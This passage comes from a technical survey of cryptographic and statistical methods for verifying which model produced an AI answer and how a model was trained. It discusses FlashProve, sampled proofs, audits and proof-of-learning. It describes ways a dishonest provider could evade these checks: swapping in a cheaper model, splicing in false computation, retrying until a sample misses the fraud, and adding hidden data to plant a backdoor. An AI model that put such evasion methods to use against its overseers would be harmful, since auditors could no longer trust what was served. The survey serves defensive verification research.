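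Batching accounts for much of the speed. A single proof takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, because the proofs share the data that ties them to the committed weights. Batches of 64 raise the speed to 123 tokens a second, but they are unreliable on 80-gigabyte GPUs according to FlashProve's documentation, as reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, most of which may be prompt. By default, each proof checks only the output token that follows the window, confirming that the model gave it the highest score, so a batch of 24 proofs checks 24 output tokens. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply in about the same time, or about 39 reply tokens a second in Anthropic's test. But Solberg notes that this option uses a looser criterion than the highest score,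 which may let some text written by another model pass.

Anthropic compared proving time with the time vLLM took to serve an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load. According to 凤凰网, the comparison covers only the prefill phase. In the earlier H100 example, serving a request takes about three times as much machine time as a prefill pass over the same text. If the same ratio held here, proving would take 20 to 30 times as much machine time as serving a request with a long answer.

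FlashProve returns the answer first and proves it afterward on separate hardware. The customer doesn't wait for the proof, but may act on a corrupted answer before finding out that the proof is missing. The 1,024-token limit is far below the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept. Even a request in the running example, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, would exceed it.

### A protocol with machine-checked guarantees

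A mistake in a proof system can let a provider pass off false claims with proofs that appear valid. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore stated the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and had a computer check the proofs of these properties.

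FlashProve comes with a fast verifier written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean. A Lean proof shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. A customer who distrusts the fast verifier can use the slow one to check an important answer.

The guarantee still has gaps. Anthropic does not promise that the written description, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and somebody has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended properties. The Lean proof of zero knowledge covers requests proved one at a time, but not the batching the system needs to reach its best speed. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

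### The integer model and the model on the server

FlashProve proves the output of its integer version of Llama 4 Maverick. Commercial services usually run floating-point models, whose outputs sometimes differ. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model's answer gives a boiling time of seven minutes and the integer model's gives eight. Solberg reports that the integer model's top next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A customer whose answer doesn't match the proven one can't immediately tell whether someone tampered with it or the arithmetic caused the difference.

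Song considers this a basic flaw of such proofs, because an honest provider that serves the floating-point model sometimes can't prove its own answer. Someone who sends enough requests can also learn about the model's hidden internal values from the pattern of missing proofs, because whether a proof is possible depends on those values. Song proposes proving random parts of the floating-point computation instead.

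A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, as Solberg proposes. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Version served | Same next token as the 16-bit model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
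| Sable's integer model | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The losses on the two tests are small but larger than those from ordinary 8-bit serving. Solberg traced about a third of the loss in text prediction to the 8-bit numbers in the attention step, so a more precise design could probably recover part of it. Sable's engine is also slower, taking 1.3 seconds to produce the first token after a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, while a standard 8-bit engine processes such a prompt in less than half a second.

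In return, a Sable proof covers more of the answer, including every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and it accepts an answer as complete even if the provider cut it short. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The provider in the running example would produce that many in less than a day. The proofs are also too large to attach to every answer, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, so Solberg intends them for auditors of open models.

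### A proof names a model without vouching for it

A valid proof ties an answer to a commitment. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment to check that it belongs to, say, Qwen2.5-32B. Customers of a closed model can't do this, so they rely on the maker to say which model a commitment stands for.

A proof can show customers that an output came from the model an evaluator tested. The evaluator publishes its test results together with a cryptographic commitment to the model, and customers check later proofs against that commitment. They still need separate evidence about the quality of the tests and the model's training history.

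Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to support limits on the pace of AI development by requiring companies to prove that certain hardware had served inference. Such proofs would not rule out a training run on other chips. A company would also need about 70 GPUs producing proofs for every GPU doing prefill, so proving all of its work would currently be impractical.

Anthropic also proposes using proofs to show that an attempt failed. Before releasing code, for example, a company could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security holes and found none. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove that many tokens in about two and a half hours, if the search could be divided into 1,024-token pieces. The proof would show how much effort the company had made, but the code could still contain a hole that the model missed.

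### Verification through private computation

A provider that can't read the requests will find it harder to corrupt a particular answer or recognize a test. In secure multi-party computation, several machines compute a result together without any of them seeing the customer's input.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two protocols that use privacy in this way to verify answers. One of them, logit fingerprinting with noise, ran on top of SIGMA, an existing multi-party method. It completed one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method available for comparison. It resisted many kinds of attack, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof.

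SIGMA alone keeps requests private but doesn't verify anything. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that does both using two servers. Either server may cheat, but the two must not cooperate. Neither learns the customer's request, and the customer checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and adds no work for the servers beyond ordinary inference. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the customer stores 179 megabytes instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model.

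Paying two servers is much cheaper than paying for a zero-knowledge proof, but the customer has to find two operators that will not collude.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, needs only one server. In its simpler mode, the server sees the prompt as usual, runs the model and sends the result of every large matrix multiplication to the customer's computer. That computer repeats the steps in between, which take less computation, and checks the multiplications with a variant of Freivalds' algorithm.

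The original algorithm doesn't help here, because decoding multiplies each weight matrix $M$ by a single list of numbers. Combining the rows of $M$ at random would take the customer as much work as the multiplication itself. Combining only 100 of 4,096 rows would take less work but would miss a single false number almost 98% of the time. Merbaum and colleagues first apply an error-correcting code, which spreads one false number over many positions, so that a small random sample is likely to include an affected one. The coded version of $M$ doesn't depend on the request, so somebody can prepare it once, and anyone can verify it.

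With this method, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU received 24 to 33. The server did almost no extra work. The customer returns to floating-point arithmetic between multiplications, so the model loses little accuracy (its perplexity changed by 0.2%). But the tests used a connection of one gigabit per second, which many customers don't have, and the method requires public weights.

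In the private mode, the customer hides the request by adding a random mask $x'$ to each list $x$ before sending it. The server returns $M(x + x')$, and the customer subtracts $Mx'$. Merbaum and colleagues build the masks so that calculating $Mx'$ takes little computation, using values prepared in advance. Each multiplication needs its own exchange of messages, which is too slow over the internet but practical inside a data centre, where one trusted GPU could supervise several untrusted ones. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B on H200 GPUs, the trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each generated token, excluding mask preparation.

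## Cryptographic proofs of a random part of the work

Proving an answer costs far more than producing it, about 7 cents compared with 0.14 cents per request in the running example. A provider can reduce this cost by proving only a random part of its work, either a few whole requests or a few pieces of every request. Proving one whole request in a thousand would add about 5% to the price.

Proving a random sample of whole requests or of pieces of the computation exposes a seller who uses the 8B model for 100,000 of a million answers. Proofs of whole requests, like ordinary spot-checks, will probably miss a saboteur who corrupts a single answer. With piecewise proofs, the saboteur's chance of escaping detection depends on how many pieces of the computation must be false to corrupt that answer.

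In both cases, the provider must commit to its records before it learns the sample, as with ordinary spot-checks.

### Proving a few whole requests

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for closed models. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary customers' and asks for proofs only after the answers arrive.

1. Before the service starts, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
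2. For each request, it records the logits behind every choice of token and, in mixture-of-experts models, every choice of expert. It returns a hash of this record with the answer.
3. The auditor receives the answer, reveals its identity and demands a proof.
4. The provider proves that its choices follow from the recorded logits, that the answer and the billed number of tokens match those choices, and how far the recorded logits are from the full-precision model's.

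The check on billing matters for reasoning models because customers often pay for hidden tokens that they can't count. Guo and colleagues show mathematically that overbilling is a form of model substitution, but they didn't test overbilling separately. The records take about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete them once the audit deadline has passed.

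As in a prefill check, the full-precision model follows the provider's choices at every step. One measure of the distance at each step is the total variation between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

If the provider's record gives two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the full-precision model gives them 0.62 and 0.38, the distance is 0.08. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of steps with honest 16-bit service, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% when the 8B model replaced it.

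The auditor flags a request if too many of its steps exceed the limit. Guo and colleagues chose a threshold at which they estimate fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 honest requests. They extrapolated this rate because none of their honest test requests raised an alarm. At this threshold, an audit flagged an 8-bit answer only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It flagged answers from the 8B model 42% of the time on school mathematics and at least 95% of the time on two sets of factual questions.

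An auditor can tolerate a low detection rate because it can repeat the audit. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and an audit has only a 1% chance of detecting a false answer, the survival formula for spot-checks gives a 95% chance of catching the provider within about 3,000 audits. For the 8B substitution on mathematics questions, 70 audits would be enough.

Recording the logits slowed the service by 0.3% to 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference and were not zero-knowledge. Guo and colleagues ran the check inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so the results depend on trust in the chip's maker. They consider the overhead negligible because they expect providers to prove fewer than one request in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, a provider would need at least 300 million requests a day to stay below that rate, and the overhead would be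 noticeable for a smaller one.

Guo and colleagues also argue that a rational provider gains nothing by committing to invented logits, because getting closer to the right ones takes more computation. Laundering weakens this argument, because the provider can get the 70B model's real logits with less than half the machine time that honest service takes. The tokens must still follow from the logits and a random seed, but the provider draws the seed itself. It would be safer for the auditor to supply the seed, as in Token-DiFR.

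### Proving a few pieces of every request

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proposes Sampled Layerwise Proofs, which divide a model's computation into chunks (163 for a model with 80 layers). The provider commits to the values that pass between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share one committed value, so the provider can't record one value as a chunk's output and another as the next chunk's input. The provider then proves a random selection of chunks. It also always proves the first and last chunks, because they tie the record to the prompt and the answer.

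In a test with Llama 2 70B, Lim and Yong proved three random chunks and the two at the ends, five out of 163. If one of the 161 interior chunks is false, the sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. With $M$ interior chunks, $b$ of them false, a sample of $s$ misses all the false ones with probability

$$\binom{M-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{M}{s}.$$

If one chunk were false, a sample of 20 would include it 12% of the time; if eight were false, the sample would include at least one of them 66% of the time.

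A provider that skipped the 70B model would have false chunks throughout, and even three samples would expose it. A saboteur willing to run the full computation may need only one false chunk. In principle, the saboteur could run the 70B model honestly on an altered prompt of the same length and splice in the results just after the first chunk. The sample would miss the join 98% of the time. Lim and Yong calculate that if a provider falsifies one chunk in every request, deterring it takes a penalty of about 54 times its gain from each request, even if every request gets a sampled proof.

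Committing and proving took 21 minutes for the 70B model, and verifying without access to the weights took 46 seconds. The run was still far from practical. It was limited to eight tokens, and running the integer version of the model on ordinary processors took 13.5 hours. The proofs were not zero-knowledge and used test parameters whose creator could forge proofs.

Lim and Yong measured how proving time grows with the size of the sample on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Proving seven of its 47 chunks took 277 seconds, and proving all of them took 1,256. Doubling the text from eight tokens to 16 added only 4% to the proving time, because most of the work depends on the weights. They therefore packed 12 short requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188 for separate proofs. However, the 12 requests share one random sample, so the buyer gets one chance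 to catch cheating instead of 12.

### Following random paths through the computation

A protocol from March 2026 avoids heavy cryptography altogether. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to its activations with a Merkle tree. The buyer already holds a commitment to the model's weights. It picks a random neuron in the output layer, and the provider opens that neuron's activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ that feed into it, and the weights $w_{ij}$ between them. The buyer checks that

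$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the layer's fixed non-linear function. It then picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated neurons, but substitute models often differ noticeably from the real one only in the later layers. A path crosses every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change, so checking a path would probably catch the splice that Sampled Layerwise Proofs usually miss.

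For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same computer. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the evidence was larger, at 3.4 megabytes rather than 183 kilobytes.

The speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Cryptography keeps the provider from changing its record, but the argument that a false record will fail the test relies on the statistical assumption that two models with sufficiently different outputs also have different activations along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues supported this assumption by comparing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version. On average, activations differed by about 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last. They also tried to construct false activations that would fit the real weights, and failed on all 3.5 million paths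 they checked.

These attacks don't cover everything a saboteur could do. If the saboteur changes one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it, so finding it with 95% probability would take about 12,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. They also warn that cheaters could exploit the larger rounding errors of quantized models. Every opening reveals some of the weights, so the method doesn't suit a closed model.

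*TensorCommitments* describes a related system in which the checker focuses on the layers that most affect the output. The provider commits to its activations in a tree that preserves their arrangement by dimensions such as layer and token, so opening related values together is more efficient. For Llama 2, the system added 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and checking took 0.12% of inference time. The guarantee is also statistical, because a false value in a layer that the checker doesn't open can still pass.

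### Retrying until the sample is favourable

With the Fiat–Shamir method, a provider could keep changing a commitment and hashing again to look for favorable random numbers. This doesn't help against a full proof, where a false claim has almost no chance of passing. But in a sampled proof, a sample may be quite likely to miss the false part, so the provider can generate samples in private and publish the first one that misses it.

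Lim and Yong tried this attack on GPT-2, with two false chunks among 25 candidates. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds because the attacker only had to change a value, commit to it again and compute a new sample. With ten chunks in the sample, a single random draw would have caught the cheat 65% of the time, but the attacker found a sample that missed both false chunks after three attempts on average. At that speed, an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of escaping each draw would need about three and a half hours to find such a sample.

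The simplest defence is to have someone other than the provider supply the randomness after the provider has committed. The buyer can send a random number, or both sides can wait for a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. The protocol must also limit the provider to one commitment per request. If the provider could register a thousand commitments before the beacon's next number, it could choose among a thousand samples. It would have the same advantage if it could choose which beacon number to use.

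A refusal has to count as a failed check, or at least go on the provider's record. Otherwise, a provider could respond to an unfavourable sample by reporting a crash and starting again. Honest servers also crash, so the rule needs some allowance for real faults, and a dishonest provider can use up that allowance.

In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the auditor demands a proof only after receiving the provider's commitment, which prevents this kind of retrying. In Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the buyer sends the random challenge and has to be online for the check. Anchuri and colleagues describe a secure version without this exchange as an open problem.

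### Sampling the floating-point computation

Taking enough samples also makes retries useless, because the provider could never expect to find a favourable set. *FlashProve-Next* (Song) does this for the floating-point model that the provider actually serves. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule. While it serves requests, its software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step. It commits to these records after the answer is complete, then proves a sample of the steps, in which those that require more computation are more likely to appear.

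For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the result from the server's recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within a rounding bound. The bound comes from published limits on each operation's error, as in TAO's theoretical bounds. Because each check starts from recorded values, errors don't build up across steps. Song found that checking whole layers would be useless because the guaranteed bound for Qwen3-0.6B grew to about $10^{88}$ times the change a typical layer makes.

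None of 392,928 honest steps from two small models broke the bounds. But the default settings of PyTorch, a common AI library, failed badly because they allow some sums to use lower precision. Song had to change the settings, which slowed a test server by 1% to 3%.

The proof tolerates false work up to a fixed threshold, 50% by default. At that setting, a provider can always falsify just under half of the computation, measured by cost, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, without any security guarantee limiting its chance of passing. In the running example, 499 of an answer's 1,000 tokens could come from the 8B model. Song argues that this would save less than half the cost and require the provider to keep both models loaded.

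The number of samples follows from the threshold $\sigma$, the number of attempts $Q$ that the provider might make, and the acceptable risk $\varepsilon$ that any of them succeeds:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\sigma)} \right\rceil.$$

Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and a sampling risk of $2^{-41}$. At a threshold of 50%, each sample halves the chance of escaping detection, so 105 samples (64 + 41) are enough. The system draws 105 from each of three pools (processing the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens), or 315 in all.

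| Share of false work at which the guarantee begins | Samples | Estimated proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

If the random seed comes from outside after the provider commits, Song uses only 153 samples at the 50% threshold, but this number is based on fewer attempts and a higher accepted risk.

The threshold is meaningful only if the system measures false work correctly. In one test, Song skipped half of a model's layers and recorded zeros as the inputs to their matrix multiplications. Those steps passed because zero times any weight is zero. This saved 38% of the computation, but the system counted only 0.01% of the work as false. Song now also counts a step as false when nearby steps that feed into it are false. The paper gives the corrected share as both 38% and 99%, and only 99% would exceed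 the default threshold.

On long texts, a provider can also save computation by ignoring earlier tokens that receive so little attention that the effect stays within the rounding bound. In a test with 32,768 tokens, an ideal attacker could have saved 52% to 55% of the computation this way, or 33% to 37% if the server recorded one more value for each attention calculation. Song excludes these savings from the guarantee and asks providers to publish how large they could be.

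Proofs are still slow. With 315 samples, a proof for a short answer from Qwen3-0.6B took 65 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the inference. A newer version with 153 samples and a faster GPU took nine and a half minutes, about 100 times as long. Anyone can check the proof in 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, so that proving costs no more than serving. This combines sampling responses with sampling the work within each one.

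### What a passed check implies

| Method | What it samples | What a pass implies | Who needs the weights | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | Whole requests | The provider probably doesn't cheat on a large share of requests | Only the provider | Serving slows by 0.3–1%, and each audit takes 400–900 times as long as inference |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Chunks of a request | The sampled chunks and both ends are correct for the integer model | Only the provider, though proofs may leak information about them | 21 minutes to prove and 46 seconds to check for a 70B model with room for eight tokens |
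| Random paths | One neuron per layer along a path | A very different model probably didn't produce the record | The provider, who reveals some in each check | 5.8 milliseconds to commit and 12 to check for a 7B model |
| TensorCommitments | Values in selected layers | The opened values match the commitment and pass the layer checks | A trusted party publishes the model, but the checker doesn't run it | 0.97% of inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker |
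| FlashProve-Next | Computation steps and token choices | The false share is below the threshold, apart from the excluded cheats | Only the provider | Nine and a half minutes to prove and 11 seconds to check for a 0.6B model |

A buyer who needs certainty about one answer can ask for proofs of more chunks of the same computation. In Lim and Yong's scheme, the provider can later prove all the chunks against its original commitments, as they did for TinyLlama. This would expose even a saboteur's single false chunk, but it works only if the provider has kept the full record and must respond by a deadline. Nobody has yet proved all 163 chunks of the 70B model, so for now a buyer could demand such a proof only for smaller models.

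## Proof-of-learning: evidence about where the weights came from

Checks on inference can show that a committed model produced an answer, but not how the model was trained. Its developer may have used forbidden data, exceeded a compute limit, or copied the weights from someone else. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a record of each training run so that others can check it later. The record was meant to help settle disputes over who trained a stolen model and to check the work of untrusted machines that help train one.

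### Recording a run and repeating parts of it

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. In each step, the developer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its errors with a loss function, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Settings such as the size of these changes are known as hyperparameters. Proof-of-learning works as follows:

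1. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, every $k$ steps. It also records the hyperparameters, which examples it used in each step, and hashes of those examples.
2. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier uses a statistical test to check that the initial weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
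4. The verifier chooses some pairs of consecutive checkpoints. For each pair, it starts from the earlier one, repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the later one.

Rounding makes the two sets of weights differ slightly even when the developer is honest. The verifier therefore accepts a segment if the distance between its own weights $W'$ and the recorded weights $W$ is within a threshold:

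$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta, \qquad \text{with} \quad \max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon(t)$ is the distance that rounding causes when someone repeats an honest segment, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two models of the same design trained independently on the same data.

Jia and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers, one of which they trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated that run one step at a time, the largest error was 0.1% of $d_{\text{ref}}$. When they repeated the whole run with the same initial weights and data order, the error was 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings meant to remove randomness only reduced this to 57%.

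The verifier checks the $Q$ largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Jia and colleagues chose this rule because honest changes tend to be small, while a record that joins two unrelated runs contains one large jump. A verifier that checked one random step per epoch would find that jump only once in 390 attempts. However, the developer can use the rule to predict which segments the verifier will choose, so Jia and colleagues suggested adding some random ones.

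The verifier repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training, where $S$ is the number of steps per epoch. With $S$ = 390, $k$ = 12 and $Q$ = 1, that is about 3%, but the developer has to save about 32 checkpoints per epoch. If it saves only one per epoch, as many developers do anyway, checking one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run. Storage is a bigger problem for language models, since a thousand checkpoints of a 70B model would take up 140 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

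### Why a training run is harder to check than an answer

Small differences between honest runs grow in training but not in a prefill check, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The verifier can limit this growth only by restarting from the developer's own checkpoints.

Large training runs also last for months, and some errors are inevitable. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about ten million GPU-hours. Hardware silently corrupts a result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so an honest run would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A dishonest developer could try to disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors.

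A developer can also carry out every training step correctly and still lie about which data it used, because it supplies the data itself. In inference, the buyer supplies the prompt and so knows what the input should be. To check a developer's claim by repeating the training, the verifier needs to see the data, the weights and the training methods, which may be the developer's most valuable secrets.

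### What cheaper forgeries mean for the original claim

Proof-of-learning was supposed to make forging a record take at least as much computation as training the model. Jia and colleagues supported this with experiments on several kinds of forgery, but they had no general proof and stated part of the argument as a conjecture. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that later papers produced false records that passed the check and took less computation than training. A record that passes is therefore no longer good evidence that its owner did the training or paid for the computing power.

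The original researchers accept this. All seven contributed to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which concludes that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. A training record that fails the check is still a reason for suspicion. In an ownership dispute, a timestamp from before the theft may now be better evidence than the training record.

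### Testing claims about the training data

Jia and colleagues designed their method to stop someone who wants to avoid the cost of training. A regulator may instead face a developer that has already paid for training and wants to hide what data it used. This developer might be willing to spend more on a convincing false record than it spent on the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets the stricter goal of resisting any computationally feasible forgery.

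In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. It must also derive the random seed for the run from the data:

$$s = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), \dots, H(d_a), r),$$

where $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples and $r$ is a number the developer chooses, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes even one example, the seed changes and gives a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to invent a dataset afterwards that fits the finished model.

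To check that the checkpoints match the claimed order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that language models briefly remember the examples they have just seen. They measure this memorization as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d.$$

If a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on an example $d$, the score for $d$ is 0.2. An example's score is usually highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on it and then fades, but invented checkpoints lack this peak.

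The verifier can use the same scores to detect whether a developer skipped some of the claimed data. It calculates how much each example's score rises between two checkpoints and finds the level below which 10% of unseen examples fall. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them will fall below that level too. If 3% of the claimed training examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the claimed data.

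Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 and on published checkpoints of other language models with up to a billion parameters. They estimate that the new tests, when run on 1% of the training examples, require 1.3% as much computation as the training run. Memorization was easier to detect in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The memorization tests cannot detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data. The weights changed more than usual, and repeating that segment's training exposed the addition. They acknowledge that a developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments without detection. That may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

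Their method for fixing the seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the developer doesn't have the data in advance. They describe the tests as a first proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure.

### Repeating a run exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a customer who pays a service to train a model and later suspects that something is wrong. The customer asks an auditor to repeat the training. The service and the auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, the two parties use bisection to find the disputed segment of training, which a judge can repeat.

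The hashes match only if the auditor gets exactly the same weights, even on a different type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues do the calculations in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer, whereas RepOps fixes the order of additions. The rounding removes most of the differences between machines. The rest occur when two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Suppose both machines round to whole numbers. The service calculates 2.499 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor calculates 2.501 and rounds up to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the service records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. The service records a direction only when its value is close to a rounding boundary, such as 2.5, because copying the direction elsewhere can cause errors. If the service gets 2.001 and the auditor gets 1.999, both should round to 2, but rounding down would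 give the auditor 1.

In tests of training an image classifier and fine-tuning GPT-2, the method produced identical weights for every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the service and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed record for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights each time. The auditor needed about 20 to 25 corrections per step, fewer than one in ten million of the recorded decisions.

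A dishonest service could record a false rounding direction, but this could change the result only in these rare borderline cases, so the service would have little control over the finished model. A more serious limitation is that an auditor has to repeat the entire training run. The auditor also needs access to the data and any closed model the service started from. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training across many GPUs to future work.

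### Proving a result instead of the training

A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer keep its data and weights secret, but proving every training step is slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving 78,000 steps, the number in Jia and colleagues' run, would take more than two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about 250 seconds per step for VeriLoRA, which works on a 13-billion-parameter language model but only covers fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

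zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, avoids this cost by proving how well the finished model performs. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss on medical text, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test text. The developer runs the model on that text and proves the score with sumcheck and lookup tables. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust them to suit the test.

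Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token challenge takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these totals from separate benchmarks of the model's operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Verification takes less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

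The speed is possible because the proof leaves out the training. It doesn't show which data the developer used, how many steps it ran, how much computing power it used, or whether it trained the model at all, so a company that copied someone else's weights could pass. The test text is only a few hundred words long, so a good score may be weak evidence of how the model handles other requests. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

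### The case for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it will be possible to verify the training of the largest models without giving up secrecy. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to keep the added expense to a single-digit percentage, and estimate a working prototype would take about 36 months.

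Most of the expected saving comes from proving random samples of the work. Before training, the developer commits to its data, initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. The auditor later chooses a step and some of these values. The developer repeats that step on its GPUs and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed inputs, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the original run.

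By default, the auditor samples 4,605 entries from a set of values. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$. But one layer's output in the paper's example has about 34 million entries, and if only one is wrong, the sample would include it about once in 7,300 attempts.

Sampling alone can't rule out a consistent record of a training run that never happened. The design therefore includes devices, preferably owned by the auditor, that independently hash the data moving between servers. The proofs can also include a running total of the computation and show that it stays below a declared limit, which would be useful for a treaty that caps training.

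The design addresses hidden training data too. If a developer uses $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, then a fraction $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the steps use undeclared data. With $Q$ random checks of the inputs, the auditor finds at least one such step with probability

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}.$$

Seven checks give the auditor a 99% chance of exposing a developer that used twice the declared amount. For the same chance, the auditor needs 49 checks if the developer used 10% more than declared, and about 4,600 if it used 0.1% more. The auditor could therefore still miss a small set of examples added to create a backdoor.

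The table shows the estimated cost of proofs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| What the auditor checks | Proving time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | 20 seconds | 12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | 60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | 360 |
| A complete training step | 7 hours | 14,000 |

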